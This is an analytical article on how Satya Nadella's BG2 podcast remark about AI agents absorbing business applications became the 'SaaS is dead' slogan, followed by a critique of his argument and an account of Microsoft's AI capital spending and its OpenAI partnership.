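# Satya Nadella on BG2 with Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley: AI agents and the future of business software

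## The interview and how it became "SaaS is dead"

BG2 is a podcast on technology and investing that Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley host about every two weeks. On 12 December 2024 they released an interview with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Most of it was about Microsoft's history, its partnership with OpenAI and its spending on AI. Near the middle, Nadella said that business applications would probably "collapse" once AI agents took over the rules inside them. Within weeks people were summarizing his answer as "SaaS is dead", although it did not include those words.

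Both hosts are investors. Gerstner founded Altimeter Capital, which buys stakes in technology companies, and Gurley became known at Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Nadella joined Microsoft in 1992 and became chief executive in 2014. Four days after the episode, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published a long transcript, *Microsoft CEO Nadella's latest 20,000-word insight* (2024). In it, Gerstner opens by saying that since 2014 annual revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, had grown from $1 billion to $66 billion, and Microsoft's share price had risen nearly tenfold.

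The episode lasts about 85 minutes, and the chapter list in BG2Pod's *Satya Nadella* (2024) shows how little of it dealt with business software. The first 15 minutes cover Nadella's appointment and his advice for other chief executives. The hosts reach the investment in OpenAI at 15:01, the race among AI companies at 19:42, search engines and consumer AI at 23:55, and agents at 28:07. After a minute on AI memory, the chapter "Copilot Approach to AI Adoption" runs from 39:47 to 50:26 and contains the famous answer. The next topic is Microsoft's own use of AI, followed at 56:03 by nineteen minutes on capital spending and the cost of building and running models. The last ten minutes cover OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company (1:15:15), its next steps (1:18:05), and open models, closed models and safety (1:19:43). The word SaaS does not appear in the list or in the hosts' description of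 the episode.

### The terms

SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers subscribe to and use over the internet, usually at a price per user. A business application is software that runs a company function such as sales, finance or supply chain. Salesforce sells the best-known application for managing customers and sales, a category called customer relationship management (CRM), and Microsoft sells a competing line called Dynamics. Most large vendors now deliver their business applications as SaaS, so people in the industry often use the two terms interchangeably, as Nadella did in his answer.

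An application's back end is the database and server software that hold its records, behind the screens users see. Users can create, read, update or delete a record, four basic operations that programmers abbreviate to CRUD. For example, a salesperson creates a record by entering a new customer and updates it by correcting the customer's phone number. Business logic is the set of rules for who may do what to the records, such as a rule that a manager must approve any discount above a certain size.

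An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools and other software. An agent asked to renew a customer's contract might look up the old terms in one database, check for unpaid invoices in another and then draft the renewal email.

### The question and the answer

The question arose because Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had spent the autumn of 2024 attacking Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft was adding to its products. *Satya Nadella Bends the Knee to Marc Benioff on Rise of Agents* (Evans, 2025) reproduces a post from late October in which Benioff called Copilot "a flop", accused Microsoft of rebranding it as "agents" in a panic, and asked, "Clippy 2.0, anyone?" Clippy was the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help to Microsoft Office users in the late 1990s. Benioff also used the post to promote Agentforce, Salesforce's own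 agent product.

According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, Gurley raised this. He mentioned Benioff's jibe, then asked whether Nadella worried about people who would start from scratch with AI, and whether their products would still need a tool like Excel. He raised the same doubt about CRM. The transcript was translated into Chinese and back into English, so its wording is not a reliable guide to anyone's exact words, but the speaker labels should have survived translation better. Other accounts agree on the substance but don't name the questioner. *Microsoft CEO* (Fisher, 2024), in the trade publication CX Today, describes a question about whether Microsoft's copilot-first approach would make existing infrastructure obsolete. A blogger's list of the questions, in DasarpAI's *Satya Nadella with BG2*, includes one about AI-native products that bypass traditional software, "particularly in business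 applications". The attribution to Gurley rests on one transcript, though nothing in the other accounts contradicts it.

The longest quotation of Nadella's original English is in Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?*, published in late January 2025 or later. He called the question very important, referred to "the SaaS applications, or biz apps", and said he would speak of "our own dynamics". He almost certainly meant Microsoft's Dynamics products, though Windows Central prints the word with a small d, because the rest of his answer is about them and Wallstreetcn's transcript has the product name at this point.

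Nadella then said the sentence that made the news. It begins "The approach at least we're taking", continues with "the notion that business applications exist", and ends "that's probably where they'll all collapse". The "at least" limits the claim to Microsoft's approach, and the "probably" makes it a forecast. The spoken grammar is loose, so it is hard to tell whether he meant that the applications will collapse or only the notion of them as separate things.

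Nadella was less guarded about the mechanism, which he described without saying "probably" or giving a date. Business applications, he said, are "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic", and that logic "is all going to these agents". The agents would update several databases regardless of the back end, and the logic would sit in what he called "the AI tier". After that, "people will start replacing the back ends". IT Brew's *Will AI agents upend the SaaS model as we know it?* (2025) prints the same passage with trivial differences, so the wording appears reliable.

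"Collapse" can mean to fall down, but engineers also use it to mean merging several layers of a system into one. Nadella used it the second way a little later, when he said that Microsoft itself would go "pretty aggressively and try and collapse it all". He is unlikely to have meant that Microsoft would ruin its own products. Wallstreetcn's translation seems to use this sense too, because the version translated back into English describes a kind of integration of the applications and doesn't contain the word "collapse".

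He then returned to Gurley's example, asking, "Hey, why do I need Excel?" He argued for keeping it, saying that Excel combined with the programming language Python and with Copilot was "like having a data analyst". He allowed that an AI system might one day "generate all of Excel" and that "there will be disruption", but he described Copilot as an "organizing layer" above Microsoft's existing office programs.

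### From the answer to the slogan

The first long write-up left out the story that other outlets found in the interview. Wallstreetcn's headline of 16 December led with the unsettled business model for consumer agents and the threat to advertising, and its only point about business customers was that integration with other companies' software would be the key. Its translation also softened the answer, so a reader who relied on it would have had no reason to pick that answer out.

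A week later, on 23 December, Fisher did pick it out. In his headline he described agents as transforming SaaS "as we know it", and he explained CRUD and business logic correctly. But he slightly weakened Nadella's "probably" to "could", and slightly strengthened Nadella's remark that people would start replacing back ends into an expectation that traditional back-end systems would collapse. Fisher also noticed that the Excel example fitted badly with talk of replacement, because it described software getting better and more integrated.

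The reactions Fisher collected from LinkedIn already differed from what Nadella said in the recording. Ivan Landabaso, a partner at the investment firm JME Ventures, doubted whether Nadella's timeframe was realistic, although Nadella gave none in his answer. Kane Simms, who founded the consultancy VUX World, thought Microsoft was saying that nobody would need Excel in a world of agents. That idea came from Gurley's question, which Nadella had repeated before answering.

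Over the holidays, an excerpt went viral with the claim that Nadella had predicted the "Death of Software-as-a-Service", according to Fanatical Futurist's *Microsoft CEO weighs in on AI Agents ending SaaS* (2025), which pointed out that he had said no such thing. The correction did not catch on. In January, aheadCRM's *SaaS or the Rise of the Undead* (2025), written by a CRM analyst, opened with "SaaS is dead!" and added that, going by pundits' reports, Nadella had said this "or at least something in these lines". *What did Satya Nadella mean by “SaaS is Dead”?* (2025), published by the IT consultancy Concurrency on 23 January, attributed the statement to Nadella without that caveat. It recommended listening to the whole podcast, described "SaaS is Dead" as its headline, and set out to explain what he had meant.

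The aheadCRM analyst had the quotation second hand, but he saw what was wrong with it. SaaS is a way of delivering software and charging for it, and doesn't determine where the business logic sits. A company could still rent its agents by subscription over the internet. Nadella had talked about how the architecture of business applications would change, while "SaaS is dead" is a claim about the present state of a business model.

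Windows Central's article embeds a post from r/agi, a Reddit forum about artificial general intelligence, that cuts Nadella's remarks more crudely. Its title runs several of them together, starting with the promise to "collapse it all", then the question about Excel, then the sentence about applications, which comes first in the recording. The title omits the explanation in between, about databases and business logic. It keeps "probably" but drops the word "business", so the forecast covers applications of every kind. It ends with "RIP to all software related jobs", without marking this as the poster's own comment. Nothing in Nadella's answer, as Windows Central quotes it, is about jobs.

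Video titles went further. The YouTuber Matthew Berman's commentary on the clip, summarized in Video Highlight's *Microsoft CEO’s Shocking Prediction*, had "Agents Will Replace ALL Software" in its title, in quotation marks. Berman's description of the video promotes Chatbase, a company that sells AI agents, which gave him a reason to make the prediction sound large. He may well have believed it, though, because he also told viewers that he would now hesitate to start or invest in a SaaS company. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, a reader who worked in server monitoring cited "Agents will replace all software" and "SaaS is dead" as two recent statements by Nadella. The reader then reasoned carefully from the word "all", which came from the video title.

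Some of the altered versions made Nadella sound milder. *Satya Nadella Reveals ‘How AI Agents Will Disrupt SaaS Models’*, published by the Indian magazine Outlook Business during his visit to Bengaluru in January 2025, presents a paraphrase as a direct quotation. In it, he says that business applications "may fundamentally change in the agent era", though he had said "collapse". The paraphrase probably came from Fisher's article, because both pieces misname the podcast "B2G" and describe the question in nearly identical words.

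Commentators disagreed about whom the remark helped. Evans, writing on 7 January, took it as a "huge endorsement" of Benioff, who had been promoting agents for six months. By 1 March, SiliconANGLE (2025) was presenting it as Nadella's retaliation in a "war of words", aimed at applications such as those Salesforce sells. Benioff's insult did prompt the question, but Gurley raised it, and Nadella replied by talking about Microsoft's own products. In February, IT Brew wrote that Nadella had "implied" the beginning of the end for SaaS, which fairly describes how people heard him, but its long quotation starts just after the sentence he qualified with "at least" and "probably".

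In May 2025 much the same thing happened again. Berman interviewed Nadella at Build, Microsoft's conference for developers, and Forward Future's *Satya Nadella on the Future of AI*, published on 22 May, lists a segment headed "Is SaaS Dead?" Berman summarised Nadella's BG2 answer to him as saying that the application layer would "collapse down into agents". Four days later, *Microsoft CEO just killed 99% of SaaS companies* (Baumann, 2025) presented the same words as a quotation from Nadella and called the interview an obituary for software. Medi's *Satya Nadella on the Future Beyond SaaS* reports another conversation, in which a more careful interviewer raised the slogan but immediately told Nadella that it was "not quite what you said".

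By the end of that year, the slogan had spread to sources that other people cite. IDC's *Is SaaS Dead?* (2025), published by the market research firm on 2 December, opens by stating that Nadella "declared" on BG2 that "SaaS is dead". It then argues that SaaS is changing and will survive, with agents taking over much of the work people now do in its screens and other measures replacing per-user pricing. That argument is much closer to what Nadella said than the sentence the article set out to correct. Activant Capital's *Software is dead* (2026), published by the investment firm in May, stays closer to the recording. It has him "on record" that business applications will "collapse", which is the verb he used, but it omits his "probably".

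## Nadella's argument that agents will absorb business applications

Nadella's answer on BG2 contains an argument, although he gave it in a few loose sentences. Laid out in order, it has four premises:

1. A business application is essentially a database plus business logic.
2. The business logic will move out of the applications and into AI agents.
3. Those agents will update many databases, whichever company's product holds them.
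4. Once all the logic sits in the AI tier, customers will start replacing the back ends.

People have drawn at least three conclusions from Nadella's argument, and they often confuse them. One is that the architecture of applications will change, with agents applying the rules and applications mostly keeping records. Another is that vendors will lose pricing power, because a customer who uses a product only for storage can more easily threaten to leave. The most drastic is that applications will disappear.

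The change of architecture follows from the first three premises alone. For vendors to lose pricing power, customers must also be able to replace a back end cheaply enough that vendors take the threat seriously. Applications would disappear only if customers wanted nothing from the old product, including its screens and its way of organizing records, and Nadella did not argue that this was so.

### An order with an 18% discount

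An invented example shows what would move from business applications to agents. A salesperson wants to sell goods with a list price of $50,000 at an 18% discount, for $41,000. Company policy requires a manager to approve any discount above 15%. Completing the sale means recording the order in the sales database, adding an invoice for $41,000 to the billing database, and reserving the goods in the stock database.

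Today the 15% rule would typically be in the sales application's code or settings. The salesperson types in 18, the application compares it with 15, and the order waits until a manager clicks "approve". The salesperson can't bypass the rule, because the application is the only way into the database. After approval, the order goes to the billing and stock systems through connections that programmers built and tested in advance.

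In Nadella's version, the rule sits in the AI tier, and the sales database only holds the order. The salesperson asks an agent to place the order. The agent checks the discount against company policy, asks the manager, waits for the answer and then updates all three databases. One attraction of the idea is that if the company lowers the threshold to 12%, it can change the rule once, in the AI tier, and doesn't have to find and change it in several products.

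Suppose the first two updates succeed and the third fails because the stock system is down for a minute. The customer has an invoice for $41,000, but the warehouse may sell the goods to someone else. Within one database, engineers prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Products from three vendors usually can't share a transaction, so somebody has to decide in advance whether the agent should retry the stock update (without reserving the goods twice) or cancel the invoice and reopen the order. Companies already have this problem when they connect separate applications. The rules for recovering from a failure are business logic too, so under Nadella's plan they would also have to move.

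### Is an application only a database with rules?

The first premise is a fair rough description of how programmers build business software. The usual objection is that "essentially" leaves out too much. The Benioff post that prompted Gurley's question, which Evans reproduces, works quite well as a reply to Nadella. In it, Benioff blamed Copilot's failings on Microsoft's lack of "data, metadata, and enterprise security models". Metadata is information about data, such as a note that the "amount" field on an order means the price after discount. Benioff wanted the data, language models, workflows and security on a single platform, which is what Salesforce sells.

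Nadella could answer that permissions are business logic and that the meaning of a field belongs to the database, so his description already covers them. That answer would defend this premise but make the next one harder to defend, because much more than the discount rule would have to move to the agent. To place the order, the agent must also know which manager may approve it, whether the $50,000 includes tax, and whether this salesperson may deal with this customer.

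### Can the rules move to agents?

A line of code that compares 18 with 15 gives the same answer every time. A language model reading a policy document would very probably get this case right too. But a company may process thousands of orders, many under vaguer rules, and its auditors will want to know why each one was approved. The obvious remedy is to keep the rule as ordinary code and have the agent run it.

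Nadella seems to accept something like this. In his Build interview with Berman, which a Japanese blog transcribed as *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella : 「知的コストのゼロ化」とソフト開発業界に起きる根本的な変革* (2025), he said that an AI system is stochastic, meaning that its output depends partly on chance, but that it needs to work in deterministic ways that people can inspect. If the 15% rule stays in code, someone still has to write, test and maintain it. A software vendor could sell that service, so the rules could move out of today's applications without putting the vendors out of business.

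### Do agents need the applications anyway?

theCUBE Research's *Nadella vs. Benioff* charges Nadella with contradicting himself on the third premise. Its analysts understood him to mean that agents would work directly on the databases. Later in the same clip, they point out, he suggests that agents will need to reach the applications' own logic through APIs. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program accepts from another.

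An agent that writes directly to the sales database bypasses the application's 15% rule, as does any other program with the same access. If the agent submits the discounted order through the API, the logic stays in the application, which holds the order until a manager approves it, as it would for a salesperson.

The contradiction mostly goes away if Nadella was describing two stages. At first, agents would use the applications through their APIs. Later, once all the rules were in the AI tier, companies could do without the copies in the applications. In the conversation Medi reports, Nadella describes agents working across the APIs of several SaaS products, which fits the first stage. theCUBE Research is still right that he skipped over the transition. For some time the 15% rule would exist in both the AI tier and the application, and if somebody updated only one copy, the agent might accept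 orders that the application rejected, or the reverse.

Nadella described other limits in the BG2 interview, shortly before the famous answer. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, Gurley asked whether agents would be able to act inside other companies' applications. Nadella drew a comparison with SAP, the German business software maker, whose customers license connectors that let other programs access their SAP data. He expected vendors to license access for agents in a similar way. He said that Microsoft 365 data belonged to the customer, so the customer and its IT department would have to agree before any agent gained access.

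An agent that needs a license from the vendor and permission from the customer has to treat each back end differently, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents will work the same way with any back end. Licensing also weakens the conclusion about pricing power, since a vendor that controls the connector can charge for it.

Connectors also have technical limits. theCUBE Research says that Microsoft relied on more than a thousand of them to reach outside applications, and that agents could not build a unified view of a business from so many separate connections. Nadella conceded much of this in November 2025 on Cheeky Pint, an interview show hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said connectors "kind of work, but they don't really", because too little passes through them. He wanted companies to bring the meaning of their data together in one layer, which is close to what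 Benioff had said Microsoft lacked.

One of Nadella's observations on BG2 supports the idea that the architecture will change, but counts against the idea that demand will fall. He said Microsoft licensed many SaaS products, but few employees used them directly, and a small number of people entered most of the data. With Copilot, he could prepare for a meeting with Gurley by asking which companies Benchmark had invested in, and get an answer drawn from the CRM database and the web. If other companies work this way, more people will use CRM records even as fewer open the CRM application itself.

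### Would customers replace the back ends?

Landabaso, the investor Fisher quoted, argued that adoption could take years because shifting business logic to the AI tier would be complex and companies depend heavily on their existing SaaS products. theCUBE Research estimated that the wider transition would take five to ten years. Nadella gave no date, so a slow migration would not prove him wrong, but the timing matters to anyone buying or selling software now.

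The customer's motive for replacing a back end is a weaker point in the premise. Once agents can work with an old database, a company has less reason to replace it, since that would mean moving years of orders and invoices and then showing auditors that nothing had gone missing. The company might do better to use the possibility of leaving to negotiate a lower price. Vendors could lose pricing power even if hardly any customers left.

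Nadella didn't expect the screens to disappear either. He said on BG2 that even very autonomous agents would run into exceptions and have to ask for permission, so people would need a screen to organize that work. In the example, the manager needs somewhere to see the 18% discount and approve it. Nadella had Copilot in mind for this, with Excel as one of its tools. Asked on Cheeky Pint why Excel had lasted so long, he cited the power of lists and tables and said that people start programming in it without noticing.

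### Memory and the hotel room

Gerstner's own question about agents, a few minutes before the SaaS answer, was about consumers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, had predicted that 2025 would bring "infinite memory", meaning assistants that remember what they learn about a user across conversations. Gerstner was very confident that developers would basically solve memory that year. He and Gurley thought the next tenfold improvement would come from combining memory with the ability to act on a user's behalf. He asked when he could tell ChatGPT to book him the cheapest room at the Four Seasons in Seattle for next Tuesday.

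Nadella replied that open-ended action was still very hard. An agent could operate some websites, but a flight or hotel booking might fail if the site's back end changed. He thought agents would need another one to two years before they could do much more of this. In his view, they also needed memory, the ability to use tools, and a system of permissions, so better models alone would not be enough. Gurley pressed him on whether Microsoft had made a breakthrough in memory. Nadella said yes and described an open-source project that gave an agent's memories a structure, so the agent didn't have to start from nothing each time.

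He thought business agents were further along. He said Microsoft already had 10 to 15 of them in Dynamics, for work such as writing to suppliers, updating databases and adjusting inventory. It makes sense that these came first, because a company can give its own agent an account, permissions and a stable connection, while an agent visiting a hotel's website has to work with the site as it is.

The one to two years Nadella gave end in December 2026. In November 2025, Collison said on Cheeky Pint that Stripe had recently launched purchases inside ChatGPT. These purchases worked because merchants opened their catalogs and checkouts to agents, which avoided the problem of unpredictable websites that Nadella had described. Nadella called it "early days".

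In June 2026, Nadella told two technology podcasts, No Priors and Latent Space, in a joint interview that the industry had underestimated how hard it would be to deploy AI so that it delivered value. He said that preparing the information agents need took a huge amount of effort. His best example was Miles, an agent that Azure's network team had built to handle messages and repairs in its dealings with more than 500 fiber operators. He was also "positive" that within six months people would be amazed at how much work their agents had done overnight. Eighteen months after BG2, then, he could describe a working agent, but he was still predicting that such results would become widespread. He gave no error rate for Miles, which a company would want to see before letting an agent handle discounted orders.

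### What Nadella changed

At Build in May 2025, Berman asked Nadella how "vertical" SaaS companies, which sell software to a single industry, should prepare. According to the Build transcript, he replied that a SaaS application would become "one backend" among several that agents coordinate. It would need to support MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools and data. He pointed to a demonstration that day in which agents used Dynamics and other systems of record to complete a single business process. He said vendors that only kept records and ran workflows on them faced "pretty radical change".

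In this version the old product remains as a tool for agents, and Nadella did not mention replacing it. He was also less sure of the outcome. When Berman asked whether SaaS companies would end up managing the data while platform companies such as Microsoft supplied the agents, Nadella said it was unclear to him what would happen. The Forward Future write-up conveys little of this uncertainty and also attributes Berman's summary of the BG2 answer to Nadella.

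Investors had become nervous about software shares by the time Nadella returned to BG2 in October 2025, and Gerstner brought up the original clip. Nadella said that his point had been about architecture. Vendors had built the data, the logic and the screens as one tightly connected package, and AI required them to separate the parts. He said the vendors in trouble were those whose products cost a lot per user but get little use, whereas Microsoft 365 was cheap per user and in constant use. This test obviously flatters Microsoft, but it makes sense, because customers gain most from working around an expensive product that few employees open. He also said that AI was adding documents and code to Microsoft's own data stores at a record rate, so he clearly did not expect customers to replace those back ends.

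In June 2026 Ben Thompson asked Nadella, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, whether software was dead. "I think software is alive", Nadella replied, and he repeated his account of why the package had to be split into its parts. His example was Work IQ, a product that gives agents access to the database underneath Microsoft 365, which previously only Microsoft's own applications could use. On Latent Space he described asking an agent to go through the previous week's design meetings and propose changes to a program's code.

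He expected this to change how vendors charge. Serving agents that query a database around the clock is expensive, so he told Thompson that vendors would combine a price per user with a charge for usage. He was skeptical of charging by results, because customers stop liking the idea once they get a good result and have to share it. He thought vendors could benefit from the change, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that agents will take away their pricing power. Microsoft had benefited in a similar way when it moved its server products to the cloud and gained many subscribers who had never bought a server.

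Nadella's argument changed most in the Latent Space interview. He said the data models underneath SaaS applications were "super good" and saw no reason to reinvent them. A company's general ledger, the master record of its accounts, should remain a general ledger, in his view. He also wanted to keep using existing business logic, such as the definitions of company metrics that people had worked out for dashboards in Power BI, Microsoft's reporting product.

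Nadella still says, as he did in 2024, that agents will work across many products and break up the old package. He has softened his claim that all the logic will move to agents, since he now wants them to draw on existing rules and definitions. He has never formally withdrawn his forecast about back ends, but his remark about the general ledger is hard to reconcile with it.

The Latent Space hosts also asked about companies that were dropping vendors to build their own software with agents. One host suspected that some of them would return to vendors within six to nine months. Nadella's rule was to buy software whenever building and maintaining it yourself would cost more. He said maintenance could be expensive because AI will keep finding security flaws that the owner has to fix quickly. He thought companies would need one full budget cycle before it became clear when to build and when to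 buy.

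## Gerstner's questions on AI spending, OpenAI and safety

Agents need far more computing power than the screens of an ordinary business application, which means building data centers for them. A few minutes after Nadella's answer about business applications, Gerstner asked him about the cost, starting with capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, Gerstner says Microsoft's capex had grown from $20 billion in 2020 to perhaps $70 billion in 2025. It had risen in step with revenue, but some investors feared it would grow faster than revenue, and Nadella had said it might have to for a while. Gerstner asked whether this kept Nadella up at night, and when the growth would slow.

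### Buying some chips every year

Nadella began by saying that a data center lasts about 20 years and the hardware inside it about six, and that Microsoft pays for power only when it uses the equipment. One building can therefore house three generations of chips. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Microsoft would lose the most on the chips, since it could use the building for other purposes.

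He then argued that software raises the return on this spending. People had once wondered how big cloud companies could earn more than the old hosting firms, which also rented out servers. He said good software keeps the same machines busier. He described the current surge in spending as catching up, because Microsoft had built its ordinary cloud over 15 years and now every application suddenly needed AI chips as well as a database and servers. Once Microsoft had caught up, he expected AI spending to grow with demand, as it does in the rest of the cloud business.

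Gurley asked about scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Nadella still believed in them, and said Microsoft's 2019 bet on OpenAI was based on them. But he thought each further gain would be harder to get, partly because of the engineering difficulty of spreading one training run over more and more chips. He was enthusiastic about o1, an OpenAI model that uses extra computing power to reason through a problem before it answers. OpenAI could train later models on o1's reasoning, and customers paid for the extra computing whenever they used o1.

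Nadella's rule of buying some chips every year came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. For example, if Microsoft needs 60,000 chips that last six years, it can buy 10,000 a year so that they don't all age together. It then always has 10,000 new chips for training models and 50,000 older ones for inference, which means running trained models to answer requests. Nadella called this the steady state. In this example, it works only if customers want enough inference to keep five chips busy for every one used in training.

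Nadella said that doubling Microsoft's capability every year would be meaningless if he couldn't sell the result. He also thought that whoever built the best model would suffer a "winner's curse", because rivals could distill it by training a cheaper model on its answers. He compared this to piracy, since a developer can forbid it but can't easily stop it. He thought lasting advantage came from network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, and that applications were where these effects occurred. He had just predicted that business applications would collapse, so he presumably meant products like ChatGPT and Copilot.

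He was still making this argument in 2025, when Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"* reported his view that the platform, not the model, would capture most of the value. This view suits Microsoft, which owns a platform and gets its best models from another company. But it fits badly with his statement on BG2, quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sees OpenAI as the "Google, Microsoft, or Meta ..."*, that Microsoft had "two years of runway pretty much uncontested" thanks to OpenAI. He said this had helped Azure win Shopify, Stripe and Spotify, which had used Amazon's or Google's cloud. Rivals may eventually copy a leading model, but in those two years it brought Microsoft customers who might stay much longer.

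### Power shortages and $170 billion

Gerstner also asked whether Microsoft was still short of supplies. Nadella replied, "I am power [constrained], yes, I'm not chip-supply constrained" (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). Wallstreetcn's translation includes his point about chips but omits the one about power. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other customer. Nadella was optimistic about the first half of 2025 and expected to be "in better shape going into 2026".

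Nadella correctly identified what was scarce but underestimated how long the shortage would last. Seven weeks later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cloud Growth Constrained by Data Center Shortage* (2025) reported that Microsoft was struggling to build enough data centers, and its shares fell 6%. Over the summer, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the shortage to ease in the fiscal year that began in July 2025, but by October she had dropped that forecast. "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," she said, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

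Nadella returned to BG2 that month, and Gerstner asked whether Microsoft had been too conservative. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025) quotes Nadella admitting in the episode that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He lacked finished buildings with power. He still defended the caution, arguing that Nvidia was replacing its chips so quickly that a company could still be installing one generation when the next was in full production. He said he had turned down some of OpenAI's requests because a giant data center in one place, dedicated to training, made sense for OpenAI but not for Azure. That decision followed his 2024 rule. He told Patel in an interview the next month that even Microsoft's newest sites, which it can link together for a large training run, would later generate data and handle inference.

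Microsoft's spending does not appear to have reached a steady state. GeekWire reported that capex rose from $24.2 billion in the June 2025 quarter to $34.9 billion in the September quarter. Together the two quarters came to $59.1 billion, not far short of the $70 billion Gerstner had mentioned for a whole year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Microsoft's 2026 capex at about $170 billion, almost two and a half times Gerstner's figure.

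Gerstner had asked whether capex could run ahead of revenue, and it has. In the autumn of 2025 it rose 44% in one quarter, while Azure's revenue was growing by about 40% a year. The 2026 figure is nearly half of Microsoft's current annual revenue. It is also close to the $183 billion in cash that Microsoft's operations generated last fiscal year, which leaves little room for another increase. Microsoft is still in a better position than its rivals. Of the five big spenders that Quiroz-Gutierrez compares, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that its operations brought in more cash than it invested. Investors were nervous anyway, and on 30 October 2026 Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from Intel.

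Nadella's best defense is that Microsoft has had more demand than it could serve. When Gerstner suggested in October 2025 that Azure would have grown by 41% or 42%, rather than 39%, with more computing power, Nadella agreed at once. He also said that customers had already signed contracts worth $400 billion, averaging about two years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was on the same episode and predicted an eventual oversupply of computing power. "There will come a glut for sure," he said, though he didn't know whether it would take two years or six. How badly a glut would hurt Microsoft depends a great deal on OpenAI, its largest AI customer.

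### Why Microsoft backed OpenAI

In 2024 Gerstner asked why Nadella had invested in OpenAI instead of relying on Microsoft's own researchers, given that Google seemed to be ahead. Nadella said Microsoft had been working on getting computers to understand language since 1995 and needed a breakthrough. When he first met Altman and Elon Musk, they mainly wanted Azure credits, and OpenAI was teaching software to play the video game Dota 2. He became interested when they moved on to language and showed him an early memo on scaling laws.

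Nadella told more of the story of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in BG2's October 2025 episode, *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019, in what he called a "crazy structure", a nonprofit that Microsoft's board didn't really understand. Bill Gates was skeptical, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was too at first. Nadella said he pays attention when a skeptic changes his mind, as Scott did. He thought the more important decision came later, when OpenAI's technology worked in GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, and he felt able to go "from one to 10".

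Gurley asked whether Microsoft would stay out of the race to train the largest models, as he had heard Suleyman say. Nadella said it would, because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and training a second model of the same kind would waste computing power. Microsoft's own teams would concentrate on post-training (adapting a model after its main training run) and do enough basic training to keep their skills. This approach saved a great deal of money but left Microsoft dependent on a company it didn't control.

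Gerstner asked how Nadella handled competing with OpenAI, and Nadella described four relationships between the companies. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI. They were also intellectual property partners, with Microsoft contributing the computing systems and OpenAI the models. OpenAI was a large customer, which Microsoft wanted to serve like any other. Some of their products also overlapped, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's consumer Copilot. The translation is muddled on this last point, but DasarpAI's list of questions calls it "coopetition", meaning cooperating and competing at the same time.

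Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices shows how the roles can conflict. Nadella had spent ten years trying to get a search deal with Apple, yet he said he was "the most thrilled person" when OpenAI got a deal, because Microsoft would profit as an investor. The Decoder reports that he had reservations at first, since Microsoft wanted consumers to use Copilot.

### Gerstner's shares and the $1.4 trillion question

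Gerstner suggested that the best path for OpenAI might be to become a publicly traded company. Nadella was careful not to answer for OpenAI's board, saying, in Wallstreetcn's version, "We are just investors, like you." Gerstner's firm, Altimeter, owned OpenAI shares that it could sell easily after a stock market listing, so he stood to gain from his suggestion. He may still have been right, but listeners who missed Nadella's remark could have thought Gerstner's advice was disinterested.

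In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring, and Gerstner discussed its terms with Altman and Nadella on BG2. The restructuring placed a nonprofit foundation above a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The foundation held about $130 billion of the corporation's stock. Microsoft had invested $13 billion to $14 billion and owned about 27%, down from about a third. Nadella valued the 27% stake at $135 billion. Microsoft also kept royalty-free use of OpenAI's technology for seven more years, which Nadella compared to "having a frontier model for free".

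Microsoft also kept the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which don't remember earlier requests. Gerstner thought this right lasted until 2032, but Altman said 2030. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until 2032. Gerstner gave the example of a 15% share of $20 billion, which would be $3 billion. The payments would stop early if a panel of experts found that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

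Gerstner then asked what he called the biggest question he had heard all week, which was how OpenAI could pay for its computing commitments. The company reportedly had $13 billion of revenue in 2025, but it had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power over four or five years, including $250 billion on Azure. The commitments averaged at least $280 billion a year, more than 20 times its revenue.

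Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion, then said, "Brad, if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." The offer didn't answer the question, because eager buyers show that OpenAI could probably raise more money, not that it will earn enough to pay its suppliers. Altman then answered by saying that OpenAI was betting that ChatGPT would keep growing and that the company could also sell cloud computing, consumer devices and AI that automates science. "We might screw it up," he admitted, but he thought having too little computing power was a risk too. Nadella added that OpenAI had beaten every business plan it had shown him. After Altman left, Gerstner said he was "a buyer, not a seller".

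He also returned to the idea of OpenAI going public. He estimated that if it reached $100 billion of revenue and investors valued it at ten times that, it could raise $100 billion to $200 billion by selling 10% to 20% of its shares. That would cover 7% to 14% of the $1.4 trillion. Altman thought OpenAI might reach that revenue as early as 2027. He assumed it would go public someday but said he had no date in mind.

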